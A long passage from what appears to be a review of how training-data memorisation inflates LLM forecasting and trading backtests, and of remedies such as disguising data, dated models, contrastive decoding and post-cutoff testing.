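Memorisation helps a model most when the outcome was surprising, and it can help only when the training text covered that outcome. An average contamination rate over all questions would therefore be a poor guide to how much memorisation inflates the score.

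The formula assumes that memory always moves the model's answer towards the truth, so it doesn't cover cases where a model confuses two similar events. The three-quarters result is also specific to squared error. If a benchmark measures the share of coding problems solved, a model that reproduces a remembered solution half the time gets half of the possible gain.

### A jump at the cutoff

One way to estimate the inflation is to compare a model's error on questions resolved just before and just after its training cutoff. Forecasting skill should change gradually from week to week, while memory of outcomes stops at the cutoff, so a sudden rise in error there measures how much memory reduced error just before it. Economists call this design a regression discontinuity.

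Suppose a model's average squared error rises slowly from 0.12 to 0.14 over the year before its cutoff, jumps to 0.17 at the cutoff, then rises slowly to 0.19 over the next year. The two yearly averages differ by 0.05. The jump accounts for 0.03 of that difference, and the other 0.02 is the gradual change that recency would produce.

The method needs an accurate cutoff date, and the model's skill without memorisation must not jump at that date. The measured jump can understate the inflation for two reasons. Some outcomes, such as an election with decisive polls, are nearly settled before the cutoff, so a model that hasn't seen the result would get them right too. Text about recent events also takes time to build up on the web, so a model may have memorised little about the last months before its cutoff.

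The second problem could be severe. *A Test of Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) reports Llama's average recall score for stock moves in each year. The score peaked at 0.88 for 2020, then fell to 0.39 for 2021, 0.18 for 2022 and 0.016 for 2023, the last year before the cutoff. A jump measured at the end of 2023 would probably be close to zero, even though a backtest over 2020 might be badly inflated.

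A jump therefore estimates the inflation at the cutoff, not over the whole backtest. To extend the estimate, a researcher has to use results from the clean period to project how the model would have scored earlier without memorisation. Zhang and Stadie tried this with coding scores, and the implied correction for one version of GPT-4o ranged from −10.5 to +17.2 percentage points depending on the curve they fitted.

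### Comparison with a clean model

The other estimator adds a second model whose training data end before the whole test begins. If the audited model's error rises by 0.05 between the two periods and the clean model's rises by 0.02, the method attributes the remaining 0.03 to memory. This is a difference-in-differences, and it can cover the whole period before the cutoff. A researcher can then correct the score:

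honest error = measured error + estimated inflation

The clean model can be weaker than the audited one, because constant differences cancel. But, memorisation aside, the two models' scores must change over time in the same way. This is hard to arrange because a model with an earlier cutoff has older knowledge on every question and often comes from a weaker generation.

If the clean model is very weak, its scores hardly change between periods because it has too little knowledge for the date to make much difference. The method then counts the better model's benefit from recent knowledge as memorisation. A clean model whose scores fall faster over time than the audited model's causes the opposite error and hides memorisation. Researchers can check for a mismatch by comparing the two models' trends on questions that are clean for both, but they can't check the possibly contaminated period, because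 the audited model's score without memorisation is unknown there.

### Tests with planted memories

To test whether the estimators work, Zhang and Stadie planted memories in a model and tried to measure them. They trained two copies of a Qwen3.5 base model on 95 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of text. The text included invented news articles about 988 forecasting questions that had resolved before April 2026, the artificial cutoff. Both copies were trained on the same text, except that the outcomes were removed from the second copy's articles, so it gained the same background knowledge without being told the outcomes.

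The number of articles per question varied at random. On questions with no articles, the copy exposed to outcomes had no advantage. One article lowered its squared error by about 0.01, 16 articles by about 0.04, and 64 by 0.063.

This kind of extra training is more concentrated than ordinary training, but a separate experiment supports the same conclusion. The Hubble project trained models from scratch with test questions and answers inserted in the training text a known number of times. Zhang and Stadie calculated that sixteen copies raised accuracy by about 21 percentage points and a single copy by about 1. Hubble's questions have no dates, so they can't be used to study recency.

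The experiment with planted memories only partly supported the formula. When Zhang and Stadie sorted questions by how wrong the clean copy had been, the gain from sixty-four articles rose from 0.010 in the easiest fifth to 0.128 in the hardest. But the clean copy's errors affect both the sorting and the gain, so questions on which it was unlucky inflate the gain in the hardest fifth. Sorting by how uncertain the crowd was beforehand avoids this problem, and the gains were then similar across thirds (0.068, 0.068 and 0.053). With sixteen articles, the most uncertain third gained nothing, although the formula predicted a gain of 0.125. On hard questions, the models seem to have made less use of what they had read, so the formula can greatly overstate the effect there.

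The jump estimator detected the planted leak. It gave 0.052 for the copy that had read outcomes, 0.012 for the other copy, and nothing significant at a false cutoff four months earlier. But the true gain per question averaged only 0.024. Of the planted outcomes, 83% were "no", which biased the model towards "no" on every question. This bias did little harm before the cutoff, when few answers were "yes", but more after it, when over a third were. The jump included this harm, so it overstated the gain from memorisation.

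The experiment is also a weak test of the estimator's main purpose. The plain before-and-after gap was 0.053 for the copy with outcomes and 0.001 for the other, so that simpler comparison would have worked equally well here. Both copies gained some knowledge from the articles, but evidently not enough to produce the recency gap seen in the five commercial models.

### Results on released models

Zhang and Stadie applied the clean-model comparison to five recent models, using GPT-5 as the clean model. They chose it before calculating any results because its performance on later questions resembled that of their main target, Qwen3.5. The questions resolved between January 2025 and July 2026, with July 2025 dividing the earlier period from the later one. The last column shows the smallest effect the test would detect 80% of the time.

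| | Before-and-after gap | Gap after subtracting GPT-5's | Detectable effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | +0.060 | +0.020 | 0.098 |
| Kimi K2.6 | +0.024 | −0.016 | 0.047 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | +0.006 | −0.034 | 0.062 |
| GLM-4.7 | +0.009 | −0.031 | 0.052 |
| MiniMax-M3 | +0.039 | 0.000 | 0.046 |

No model showed significant memorisation after the adjustment. But the adjustment subtracted GPT-5's own gap, about 0.040, from every model's gap, so all five results depend on that one number. The adjusted gaps for DeepSeek-V3.2 and GLM-4.7 are significantly below zero, which suggests that 0.040 was too much to subtract for them and perhaps for others. When Zhang and Stadie used the much weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo instead of GPT-5, the estimate for Qwen3.5 rose from 0.020 to 0.055, as expected given the problem with weak models.

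The test could also miss substantial memorisation. For Qwen3.5, it was likely to detect only an effect of about 0.1 or more. The model's stated cutoff is just "2026", so it may have memorised outcomes from both before and after July 2025, and equal amounts of memorisation in the two periods would cancel out.

The jump method detected memorisation in one recent model, GPT-5.5. Zhang and Stadie compared its answers with forecasts by two earlier OpenAI models, which ForecastBench had archived. The earlier models made those forecasts before the outcomes occurred, so they couldn't have remembered them. GPT-5.5's advantage over the earlier models dropped by 0.078 at its December 2025 cutoff (95% interval 0.057 to 0.124).

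The result is larger than the jumps at dates where no cutoff falls, which reached 0.048, though only 60 questions came before the cutoff. It measures the whole effect of contamination at that date, which in the planted experiment was about twice the gain from memory. A second comparison, with models from other companies, gave a jump of only 0.034, which could be chance. Those models had cutoffs in January 2026 and may have memorised the same outcomes, which would make GPT-5.5's gain from memory look smaller. The same comparison showed no significant jump for GPT-5.4, Kimi K2.6 or DeepSeek-V3.1 at their own cutoffs.

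The method also works on older coding models, for which there is other evidence of contamination. On LiveCodeBench, which dates each problem by the contest it came from, GPT-4o's solve rate was 9.0 percentage points higher on problems from before its cutoff than on later ones, relative to models with later cutoffs. The difference for Claude 3.5 Sonnet was 9.5 points, but the evidence weakened when Zhang and Stadie compared problems of equal difficulty. For GPT-5, the method gave −11.9 points, which memorisation can't explain. The comparison models had improved more than GPT-5 on the later problems, so the method's assumption didn't hold.

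### Testing whether recall improves forecasts

Gao and colleagues tested whether Llama's headline ratings forecast more accurately where the recall score, which they call the lookahead propensity (LAP), is higher. Their test does not compare periods or require a clean model, and it uses the after-cutoff data only as a check.

The reasoning starts from a simple description of a contaminated forecast:

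forecast = honest forecast + γ × recall × surprise

The surprise is the part of the return that nobody could have predicted. Recall measures how much the model has stored about a given company and date, and γ is how much it uses that information when forecasting. If γ is zero, forecasts should be no better where recall is high, so if they are better there, γ is probably positive.

To measure recall from the name and date alone, a researcher needs the model's probability for each possible answer. Open models and some commercial services provide these probabilities. When they are unavailable, the researcher can estimate them by asking the same question many times and counting the answers.

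Before running the main test, a researcher should check that the recalled direction predicts the real outcome. For Llama's stock forecasts, the recalled direction predicted the outcome in the half of the sample with higher recall scores (t = 3.6) but not in the other half (t = −0.3). The main estimate also hardly changed when Gao and colleagues controlled for Llama's confidence in its headline rating, so the recall score isn't just a measure of that confidence.

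The test assumes that returns are equally unpredictable at every level of recall, which is doubtful for this sample. Recall peaked in 2020, when share prices moved far more than usual. A good or bad headline that year would tend to precede a larger return in percentage points, so the test could give a positive result even for a model with no memory. Dividing each return by the stock's recent volatility, or leaving out 2020, would show how much of the finding remains.

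Even a valid positive result shows only that memory contributes to a score, not how much. The estimate at zero recall can hardly represent the model's general ability without memory, because the ratings predicted returns about three times as strongly in 2024, when the model recalled nothing. That estimate is therefore a pooor basis for concluding that memory accounts for about a third of the ratings' predictive power.

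The test can also miss near-perfect memorisation. If a model reproduces the exact outcome for some dates and has memorised nothing about the others, returns can rise one for one with its forecasts in both groups. The slope that the test measures is then the same for both, even though the forecasts are far more accurate for the memorised dates.

### From forecasts to a portfolio's return

Both of Zhang and Stadie's estimators suit yes-or-no forecasts because there are hundreds of separate outcomes, the error on each has a fixed maximum, and a crowd forecast shows how hard each question was. The LAP test is closer to trading because it can handle returns, but it too needs thousands of forecasts for separate companies and dates. A portfolio produces only one series of returns, and its positions tend to move together.

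This makes a jump at the cutoff almost impossible to measure. An annual Sharpe ratio estimated from three months of data has a standard error of about 2, so the standard error of the difference between the three months before and after the cutoff is about 2.8. By Zhang and Stadie's standard, memory would have to raise the Sharpe ratio by about 8 for the effect to be detectable. With four years of data on each side, the required increase would still be about 2, and no current model has four years of data after its cutoff. Wang reports similar noise across 26 leaderboard entries, where the 95% interval for a run's Sharpe ratio was typically 3.9 wide.

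Removing the market's effect from the returns would reduce the noise, since market and style exposure accounted for 78% of the return in Wang's median run. But a model that remembers the 2020 crash may profit by holding less stock that February. Subtracting what its exposure earned each day would remove that profit along with the noise.

The partial-memory formula doesn't carry over either. If an agent buys a stock whenever it thinks the chance of a rise is above 50%, a half memory of a rise that moves its forecast from 0.6 to 0.8 changes nothing, because it would have bought anyway. A half memory that moves the forecast from 0.4 to 0.7 makes the agent buy a stock it would have skipped, and it earns the full gain. The effect on returns depends on the agent's rules for choosing and sizing trades, so the same memory could add nothing to one agent's returns and a great deal to another's.

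Some studies have compared portfolios more directly. *TradingMoE* (2026) ran its cryptocurrency trading system over 2025 with Qwen2.5-7B, released in September 2024, and with Qwen3.5-9B, released in March 2026. Only the newer model could have read about 2025, and the results differed only modestly. That is encouraging, but the newer model may be better or worse at trading for other reasons. It would help to run both models on a period after both cutoffs and subtract the difference in their results from the 2025 difference, although a few months of returns would again leave a wide margin of error.

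*MemGuard-Alpha* (2026) tried to filter out trading signals that the model seemed to have memorised and found no benefit for the portfolio. This could mean that memorisation had little effect on the returns or that the filter removed the wrong signals.

A more promising approach is to audit the forecasts behind the trades. At each decision, the agent could record its probability that each stock will beat the market over the next 20 days. With 56 stocks and weekly decisions, that gives about 2,900 forecasts a year. Far fewer of them would be independent, because stocks move together and the 20-day periods overlap. The jump, the clean-model comparison and the LAP test could all use these forecasts.

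To turn the result into a corrected return, a researcher would have to replace each contaminated forecast with an uncontaminated one and rerun the trades. The estimators do not provide these replacements, because they give only the average inflation over many forecasts.

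## Hiding or removing what the model remembers

Researchers have also tried to keep the model's memory out of the agent's decisions, so that backtests over years the model has read about are still usable. They tell the model to ignore later events, disguise the data, use models trained only on older text, subtract the memory while the model writes its answer, or alter the history itself.

Investment firms have the same problem. In *The Self-Driving Portfolio*, Ang, Azimbayev and Kim (2026) describe a system of 44 agents that divides money among 18 asset classes. They concede that such systems "cannot be completely backtested" because the models' training text covers market history. They reduce the resulting bias where they can, but their techniques are proprietary, so outsiders can check little of this work.

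### Telling the model to ignore the future

The simplest remedy is a sentence in the prompt, such as "use no knowledge of events after 29 March 2019". This works only if the model can identify and leave out knowledge from after that date. *MemGuard-Alpha* cites a Federal Reserve study in which models recalled the dates of economic announcements only roughly, sometimes with errors of several days. Even when following the instruction, such a model might use a figure shortly before its release because it misdated the announcement.

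Lopez-Lira and colleagues tested instructions of this kind on GPT-4o. They asked for US economic growth in each quarter from 1990 to 2023 and told the model not to use any information from after 2010. They put this instruction in the system message (the developer's standing instructions), the user's message containing the question, or both. They counted an answer as correct if it correctly placed growth above or below 2.5%.

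| Place of the instruction | Correct, 1990–2010 | Correct, 2011–2023 | Average error, 2011–2023 | Unanswered, 2011–2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System message | 97.6% | 98.0% | 0.05 points | 1 of 51 |
| User's message | 98.8% | 66.7% | 0.61 points | 32 of 50 |
| Both | 97.6% | 69.2% | 0.59 points | 38 of 51 |

The instruction had no visible effect when placed in the system message, but in the user's message it made the model decline most questions about later years and do much worse on the rest. The paper's conclusion that instructions fail therefore fits the first row better than the other two.

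But the other two rows don't show that the instruction worked. Nearly all the errors after 2010 were overestimates, of about 0.6 points. An honest forecaster in 2010 could have made that mistake by expecting growth to return to its old pace, but so could a model that knew the real figures and imitated such a forecaster. Lopez-Lira and colleagues show that fine-tuning a model to forget a period leaves the same doubt, since the model may only have learned not to reveal what it knows.

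In a second test, which gave a clearer result, the researchers asked GPT-4o for the S&P 500's closing level on each trading day and told it to use no information from after the previous day. Its answers implied the right direction for the index's move 69.6% of the time, compared with 80.6% without the instruction and 42.2% on days after its real training cutoff. Nobody can forecast the index's daily direction with 70% accuracy over three decades, so the model was still using its memory.

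Wording the instruction more strongly may not help. The standard prompt in Li's trading tests already told models to ignore later events. Li replaced it with a longer warning that told them to treat any later knowledge as inaccessible and its use as a violation. Eleven models traded an S&P 500 fund over 2010 to 2020, and their average Sharpe ratio was 0.34 with the standard prompt and 0.38 with the longer warning. If memory had been helping and the warning had blocked it, the average should have fallen. With one run per model, a difference this small could be chance.

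### Disguising companies, dates and prices

Blind runs are based on the assumption that a model can use its memory only if it recognises the company or the date. Wang's rta-bench-1 therefore disguises both, along with price levels. Suppose stock C starts a test at $50 on 1 April 2019, and an analyst expects it to reach $60. In a blind run, the agent might see stock S17 on day 1 at a price of 100, with a target of 120. The target is still 20% above the price, but neither number matches the figures for C that the model may have seen in training. The program also removes dates from headlines and hides the names of well-known executives and products.

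In 2023, Paul Glasserman and Caden Lin compared forecasts based on original headlines with forecasts based on the same headlines without company names. *MemGuard-Alpha* describes their work as the first systematic study of look-ahead bias in GPT's ratings of news. If memory had been the main influence, the original headlines should have done better within the training period, but the anonymised ones did better.

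Their explanation was that a company's name can distract the model. A model biased in favor of Apple, for example, may rate bad news about Apple too favorably. The difference between a named and a blind run therefore combines the effects of memory and distraction. If memory added 3 percentage points to an agent's return and distraction reduced it by 4, the named run would return 1 point less than the blind run, and the backtest would appear unaffected by memory.

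Wang compared 43 pairs of named and blind runs, matching each pair by model, period and random seed. The named runs returned 1.3 points more on average. Their betas were also higher in 38 of the 43 pairs, by 0.21 on average, so the agents took more market risk when given the names. The named runs did not produce more significant alphas. A general preference for famous companies would explain this better than memory of later prices, especially since GPT-5.6 Luna also held more stock when given real names in 2022, when the market fell.

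Other systems disguise the data without making such a comparison. *Can Blindfolded LLMs Still Trade?* (Jeon and Lee, 2026) presents BlindTrade, which trades stocks that were in the S&P 500 on each date. It changes Apple's ticker to "STOCK_0026" and replaces names such as iPhone and Tim Cook in the news. Four language-model agents score each stock, and two other programs combine the scores and choose a portfolio of 20 stocks. From January to August 2025, BlindTrade had a Sharpe ratio of 1.40, compared with 0.64 for an S&P 500 fund.

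The reported margin of ±0.22 covers only the variation among 20 random seeds. A Sharpe ratio measured over 145 trading days has a standard error of about 1.3, so the test is far too short to establish an advantage over the index. Jeon and Lee also report that the strategy had less alpha in steadily rising markets when they extended the test to include 2024.

In a check for leaks, randomly reassigning BlindTrade's scores among the stocks reduced the correlation between scores and later returns from 0.015 to 0.0004. This shows that the scores contained some information about individual stocks, but shuffling would destroy a remembered signal as thoroughly as a genuine one. Wang points out that BlindTrade makes recall harder but doesn't measure how much remains.

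### Recognising a company without its name

Lopez-Lira and colleagues masked the names, numbers, places and dates in chief executives' opening statements from earnings calls between 2006 and 2023, then measured how often GPT-4o could identify the company and the quarter. One statement mentioned retail design centres, delays to a large order and a change in the tax laws. GPT-4o correctly named the furniture company Ethan Allen and the first quarter of 2018.

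It recognised Apple, Meta and Microsoft in every call, and the other four of the seven largest technology companies in at least 85% of their calls. Accuracy was 66% for large companies in general and 31% for small ones. Dates were harder to identify. The model named the right quarter for 93% of Apple's calls but only 2% of Meta's. If the model recognised Meta but not the quarter, it couldn't recall the next month's return, but it could still favour the stock because Meta did well over the long run.

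GPT-4o identified companies less often when it had less text. Given a month of masked headlines about one company, it recognised the seven technology companies 70% of the time. Given a single masked headline, it identified the very largest companies 7.5% of the time. Lopez-Lira and colleagues compare this with 1.4% for random guessing, but always naming the company with the most headlines would have scored 7.0%, so a single headline helped the model very little.

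Recognising a company also doesn't prove that the model has memorised what happened to it. Recognition harms a backtest when it leads the model to recall later results. GPT-4o identified 29% of the companies in monthly groups of headlines from after its cutoff, compared with 21% in those from before it. The later headlines weren't in its training data, so it must have identified those companies from general knowledge of their businesses.

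Numbers are easier to disguise than text. *From Knowing to Doing* (2026) presents KTD-Fin, a benchmark that tests LLM agents on masked data for Chinese stocks. The paper checks the masking by asking ten leading models to identify the stock and date from the same data a trading agent would see, for 200 combinations of stock and date. The best model included the right ticker among five guesses 10.2% of the time. No model identified both the ticker and the date (to within seven trading days) more than 1.5% of the time. These rates were only slightly above chance.

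This is good evidence against easy recognition, but a trading agent sees the same disguised stock week after week, which may provide more clues than a single set of data. Working out the date can also help a model, even if it can't identify the stock. Blind prompts in rta-bench-1 still include readings of the VIX, an index of expected market volatility. A VIX above 80 would point to late 2008 or March 2020, and a model that recognised either crash might also remember the recovery.

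### What a disguise takes away

A thorough disguise removes information that an honest investor would use. A $765 million loan could transform Kodak but would hardly matter to Apple's shareholders, yet headlines about the two loans look alike when the company's name and size are hidden. An agent that doesn't know the date can't allow for Christmas sales or prepare for a scheduled announcement.

Lopez-Lira and colleagues therefore set two conditions for a valid disguise. The model's answer must not depend on knowledge of later events, and the model must still do better than chance. If it does badly, it may have no skill, or the disguise may have removed information it needed. Even a good result comes from a different task than real trading, where the agent can see company names.

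Joseph Engelberg and colleagues, who developed the masking method used on the earnings calls, found that masked text had similar sentiment to the original and predicted returns about as well. This is some evidence that news keeps much of its value without names, but a model that still recognised many of the companies would produce the same result.

In an earlier version of their paper, Lopez-Lira and colleagues proposed rewriting text as "anonymized economic logic", which would keep the economic argument but remove identifying details. They reported that this had strong potential, but the proposal no longer appears in the abstract of the December 2025 version. Rewriting also requires selecting which details to keep. If a language model selects them, it may keep those that later proved important, which would reintroduce look-ahead bias.

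### Models trained only on older text

A model trained only on text from before the test period has no later information to hide or remove. Such dated models are the closest practical version of the imaginary twin used to define parametric look-ahead bias.

In 2025, Songrun He, Linying Lv, Asaf Manela and Jimmy Wu introduced ChronoBERT and ChronoGPT, two series of dated models. For each series, they trained a model on text up to 1999 and saved a copy, then continued training it on later text in date order, saving a new copy for each year. A backtest of a trade in March 2019 would use the copy whose text ends in 2018. ChronoBERT turns text into numbers for use in another statistical model, while ChronoGPT can also generate text. A later version of ChronoGPT was also trained to follow instructions, which a trading agent must do.

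This approach limits how capable the model can be. The earlier the cutoff date, the less digital text is available for training, and training a separate copy for every year is expensive, so the models are far smaller than commercial ones. The loss may be small for some tasks. When He and colleagues predicted next-day stock returns from news, their models produced Sharpe ratios comparable to those of a much larger Llama model. They concluded that look-ahead bias was modest in that task. But a separate statistical model, trained on past returns, made the final forecasts and could compensate for a weaker language model. An agent that has to weigh news against prices and manage a portfolio depends much more on the language model.

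The Pitinf models that Benhenda tested are a more recent commercial example. They could run a full trading agent, but their training data ends in January 2020. This prevents contamination in tests on any later period, but a model trading in 2024 would have no information about the pandemic unless the prompt supplied it. A series of models with a new cutoff each year avoids such a large gap.

A dated model's results apply only to that model. Suppose an agent beats the market by 10 points a year in a backtest with a current commercial model, and by 2 with a dated one. The 8-point difference could come from the commercial model's memory, its greater skill or both. The dated model's result does show what a weaker system without that memory could have earned. Testing the stronger agent requires an equally capable dated version of the commercial model, which only that model's developer could afford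 to train.

The remedy also relies on accurate dates in the training text. According to *Large Language Models*, a valid forecasting test requires a guarantee about what the model has read. An article marked 2005 may contain a correction from 2010, just as pages that pass a search engine's date filter can contain later news. Asking the model about elections or crashes after its cutoff date would reveal large errors of this kind, but could easily miss a few misdated articles.

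### Subtracting the memory from each answer

FinCAD, the method in Li's paper, tries to cancel the memory of an existing model without retraining it. When a language model writes, it gives every possible next word a score, and words with higher scores are more likely to appear. FinCAD changes these scores in three steps:

1. **Find a prompt that brings out the memory.** A program tries different instructions on up to 200 past cases from 2005 to 2015. The model receives a stock and a date but no market data, and says whether the stock rose or fell over the next quarter. The program keeps the instruction that produces the most correct answers.
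2. **Decide how much to subtract.** The model completes the phrase "After [date], [stock] stock went", and the program measures how strongly it prefers "up" or "down". The subtraction is larger if the model's confidence varies from date to date and is higher than usual on this one. A belief that is equally strong on every date leads to little or no subtraction.
3. **Write the answer from two prompts at once.** One prompt contains the market data. The other contains the memory instruction, the stock, the date and the task, but no data.

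For every next word, the program then calculates

adjusted score = (1 + α) × score with data − α × score from memory

where α is the strength from the second step. Suppose the scores with data are 2 for "buy" and 1 for "sell", which gives "buy" a 73% chance if those are the only options. The memory prompt scores them at 3 and 0. With α = 0.5, both adjusted scores are 1.5, so the chance of buying falls to 50%. With α = 1, it falls to 27%, because the memory favoured buying even more strongly than the data did.

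Li tested FinCAD on five open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. The agents saw only price data and traded one stock at a time, first over 2010 to 2020 and then in 2025, after every model's stated cutoff. The table shows how much FinCAD changed the final value of the portfolio for two models. The last two stocks in the table are those of a medium-sized company and a small one.

| | Phi-4, 2010–2020 | Phi-4, 2025 | Qwen2.5 14B, 2010–2020 | Qwen2.5 14B, 2025 |
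|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | −37.5% | 0.0% | −78.2% | 0.0% |
| Microsoft | +1.2% | 0.0% | −60.8% | +8.0% |
| Apple | −19.5% | 0.0% | −17.9% | +1.1% |
| Netflix | −22.3% | 0.0% | −42.0% | 0.0% |
| Amazon | −17.2% | 0.0% | −28.2% | 0.0% |
| Pool Corporation | +3.0% | +9.8% | −26.7% | −9.7% |
| Boston Beer | −18.8% | +15.7% | −0.9% | +10.2% |

For the five large companies, FinCAD roughly followed the expected pattern, usually reducing results in the years that the models had read about and mostly leaving the 2025 results unchanged. But the 2025 results for the other two companies changed by about 10% to 16%, even though the models had no 2025 outcomes to remember. FinCAD must have removed or changed something other than remembered outcomes there.

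The falls before the cutoff are also hard to interpret. Buying and holding any of the five large stocks would have multiplied an investor's money by 6.5 to 41 times, so anything that made an agent hold less stock would have reduced its profit. Without FinCAD, Qwen2.5 14B earned less than buying and holding on all five, though an agent making good use of its memory should have earned more. But FinCAD raised Llama 3.1 8B's average final value by 26.5%, mainly because of one large gain on Apple.

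For four of the five models, the subtraction was strongest in the early 2010s and then faded. Its strength for Phi-4 averaged 0.68 in 2010 to 2012 and 0.03 in 2016 to 2018. In recall tests on other models, memory of stock prices was stronger for recent years, so FinCAD's measure of confidence may be detecting something other than memory.

Li also ranked 11 models. FinCAD raised the average correlation between their ranking on 2010 to 2020 data and their ranking in 2025 from 0.78 to 0.85, but the improvement disappeared when Li left out Qwen2.5 14B. Hiding the fund's name reduced the correlation to 0.55, and the stronger warning reduced it to 0.48. Hiding the name was a weak test of disguise because the prompt still showed the date and the price of an S&P 500 fund.

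Removing memory should leave a model's other abilities intact. On five general tests of reasoning and knowledge, four models' average scores changed by between −1.7 and +2.2 points. A fifth model, DeepSeek 7B, lost 4.3 points on average and 21.3 on school maths problems. These tests used a fixed subtraction, so they don't show whether the variable version harms a model's judgement about stocks.

Li acknowledges that the existing trading tests can't separate the influence of memory on a portfolio from legitimate influences. A direct test could use the two models that Zhang and Stadie trained, only the first of which was trained on the outcomes. If FinCAD removes memory, it should move the first model's forecasts towards the second's and leave the second's unchanged. FinCAD needs the model's word scores, so researchers can't apply it to a commercial model that returns only text.

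### Strategies tested on altered markets

*Profit Mirage*, by Li and colleagues, introduces FactFin, which uses the language model to write a program that makes the trading decisions. A search tries variations of the program and keeps the better ones. A simulator also alters the market data, as in the paper's experiment on existing agents, and FactFin favours programs whose decisions change a lot in response.

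Once written, a program can't draw on the model's memory at each date, and a reader can inspect it for hidden dates or company names. But the model that writes the rules was trained on text about which ones worked. It might write a program that buys chipmakers' shares whenever they fall by 10%. That rule contains no date, but the model may have written it because chipmakers boomed in the 2020s.

FactFin's decisions stayed the same in 24% to 34% of the altered cases, depending on the asset, compared with at least 64% for each of the nine other systems. The comparison unfairly favors FactFin because it selects programs using the same measure. A low figure also isn't necessarily good, since a sensible strategy should react to a change in earnings but ignore a meaningless change in the price. An agent that chose at random between buying, selling and holding, with equal probability, would make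 the same decision 33% of the time.

FactFin also earned more than the other systems on all six assets from July 2024 to June 2025, after the training cutoff of GPT-4o, the model it used. It returned 36.7% on Apple, for example, while buying and holding lost 3.4%. GPT-4o had no memory of those months, so removing memory can't explain the higher profits. In a separate comparison, adding the simulator raised the return on Tesla over the same period from 131% to 165%. The simulator may have improved the strategies in some other way, or the gain may be luck, since the system searched through many programs.

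A more basic problem with altered markets is that real prices can't fairly score trades based on invented news. Suppose a researcher replaces a good earnings report with a bad one but keeps the real prices that followed. An agent that sensibly sells the stock will miss a rise caused by the original report. To score the trade fairly, the researcher also has to invent prices based on how investors would have reacted, so the test measures whether the agent agrees with the researcher's model of the market.

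Invented markets are more useful for checking the testing software. An agent that consistently makes money on a random walk has probably found a leak. A researcher can also plant a known pattern and see whether the agent finds it. Success shows that the agent can use such a pattern, but the agent could still have no advantage in real markets, where useful patterns are weaker and often disappear once investors discover them.

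### Choosing and checking a remedy

Each remedy depends on an assumption that researchers can test only in part.

| Remedy | What it assumes | Known failure | What can check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | The model can identify later knowledge and ignore it | GPT-4o still recalled the direction of many daily index moves | Accuracy no forecaster could reach reveals failure |
| Disguise | The model needs a name or date to use its memory | GPT-4o recognised companies from masked earnings calls | Asking models to identify the data |
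| Dated model | No later information is in the training text | Its results don't apply to a stronger model | Auditing the text and asking about later events |
| FinCAD | The memory prompt brings out the knowledge that affects trades | It changed some results after the cutoff | Planted memories and dates after the cutoff |
| FactFin | Reacting to altered data means not relying on memory | Random decisions also score well | Inspecting the code for dates and names |

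Gao and colleagues' recall test offers another check for forecasts. A researcher could apply an instruction, a disguise or FinCAD, then test whether the forecasts are still more accurate for the companies and dates the model remembers best. If they are, memory is probably still affecting the forecasts. Finding no such difference would be reassuring only with enough forecasts to detect a remaining effect.

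Most people who test trading agents use commercial models, which they can't retrain and whose word scores they often can't see. For them, disguise is the most practical of these remedies, particularly when the agent trades on numbers alone. A useful report would include the results with and without the disguise, and how often the same model could identify the disguised stocks and dates. If the agent relies on long company documents, the model is still too likely to recognize the company, so the test needs data from after the model's cutoff.

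## Testing after the training cutoff and in live markets

If an agent is tested on months after its model's training data ended, the model cannot have memorized the outcomes, so testers don't need to disguise the companies or dates. A post-cutoff backtest does this by replaying a recent period that the model supposedly never read about, while a live evaluation has the agent trade in the present, before anyone knows the outcomes.

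### What a live test rules out

A model can memorise an outcome only from text written after the outcome. When an agent chooses a trade today, no text reporting tomorrow's price exists yet. This is true whatever the model's stated cutoff, even if nobody outside the company that built it can inspect the model.

Live testing also prevents some of the older backtesting errors. The agent gets company accounts and economic statistics as first published, so later corrections can't affect its decisions. A stock list fixed on the first day can't favour companies that go on to do well, because nobody knows yet which ones will.

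But live testing addresses only hindsight. A live test can still be too short, ignore trading costs, or reward an agent for holding stocks while the market rose. The organisers can also run many versions and publish only the best one, or drop models that did badly.

### A backtest on recent months

*StockBench* (Chen, Yao and colleagues, 2025), the best-known post-cutoff backtest, had 13 models trade the 20 stocks with the highest weights in the Dow Jones index over the 82 trading days from 3 March to 30 June 2025. Each agent started with $100,000 in cash and made its decisions when the market opened. It saw prices, its own recent trades and up to five news articles per stock from the previous 48 hours. It could also request figures such as dividend yields for stocks it wanted to examine more closely. The researchers ran every model three times and averaged the results.

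Buying equal amounts of the 20 stocks and holding them returned 0.4%. In the paper's results table, eight of the 13 models earned more than that, and the best earned 2.5%. All 13 also had a smaller maximum drawdown (the largest fall from a peak) than the buy-and-hold portfolio. These results conflict with the paper's abstract, which reports that most models struggled to beat it. Nguyen and Pham repeat the abstract's point in their survey.

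These leads are weak evidence of skill. Kimi-K2, which ranked first on a combined score, returned 1.9% on average, with a standard deviation of 1.7 percentage points across its three runs. GPT-OSS-120B's standard deviation was 3.9 points. The simulation charged no trading costs, which favours agents that trade daily over a portfolio that trades once. The agents also began with cash, while the buy-and-hold portfolio was fully invested from the first day. Any agent that kept some cash would tend to have a smaller drawdown, whether or not it foresaw the fall.

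Test design mattered as much as the choice of model. When Chen and colleagues varied the number of stocks, Kimi-K2 returned −4.6% with five, 3.2% with ten, 1.9% with 20 and −0.5% with 30. Some of this difference must come from how the added stocks performed.

### How a clean period can be contaminated

Chen and colleagues call their benchmark contamination-free because its test period falls after the models' knowledge cutoffs. This reasoning can fail in at least four ways.

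**A model's stated training cutoff may be wrong.** Kong and colleagues pointed to such cases. Testing whether the model recalls events from the backtest months can reveal others, although a poor score doesn't prove that its training data excluded the period.

**Later training may use newer text.** Companies keep training a model after the main stage, often on more recent documents and conversations, and the stated cutoff may not account for them. StockBench tested the July 2025 versions of the Qwen3 models, which were released after the test period ended. Their training data could therefore have included text about that period, though the dates alone don't show that it did.

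**A company can update a commercial model without changing its name.** A researcher who runs the backtest months later may then be testing a model with a later cutoff than the documentation states. Using a dated version of the model and recording which version answered each request reduces this risk. With an open-weight model, the researcher can keep a copy of the weights.

**The agent may look up the answer.** Web search can show an agent news from after the simulated trading date, even if its model's training data ended before the test period. StockBench instead gives agents articles that the researchers collected beforehand with a date restriction. This is safer, but it could still let through pages that publishers updated later.

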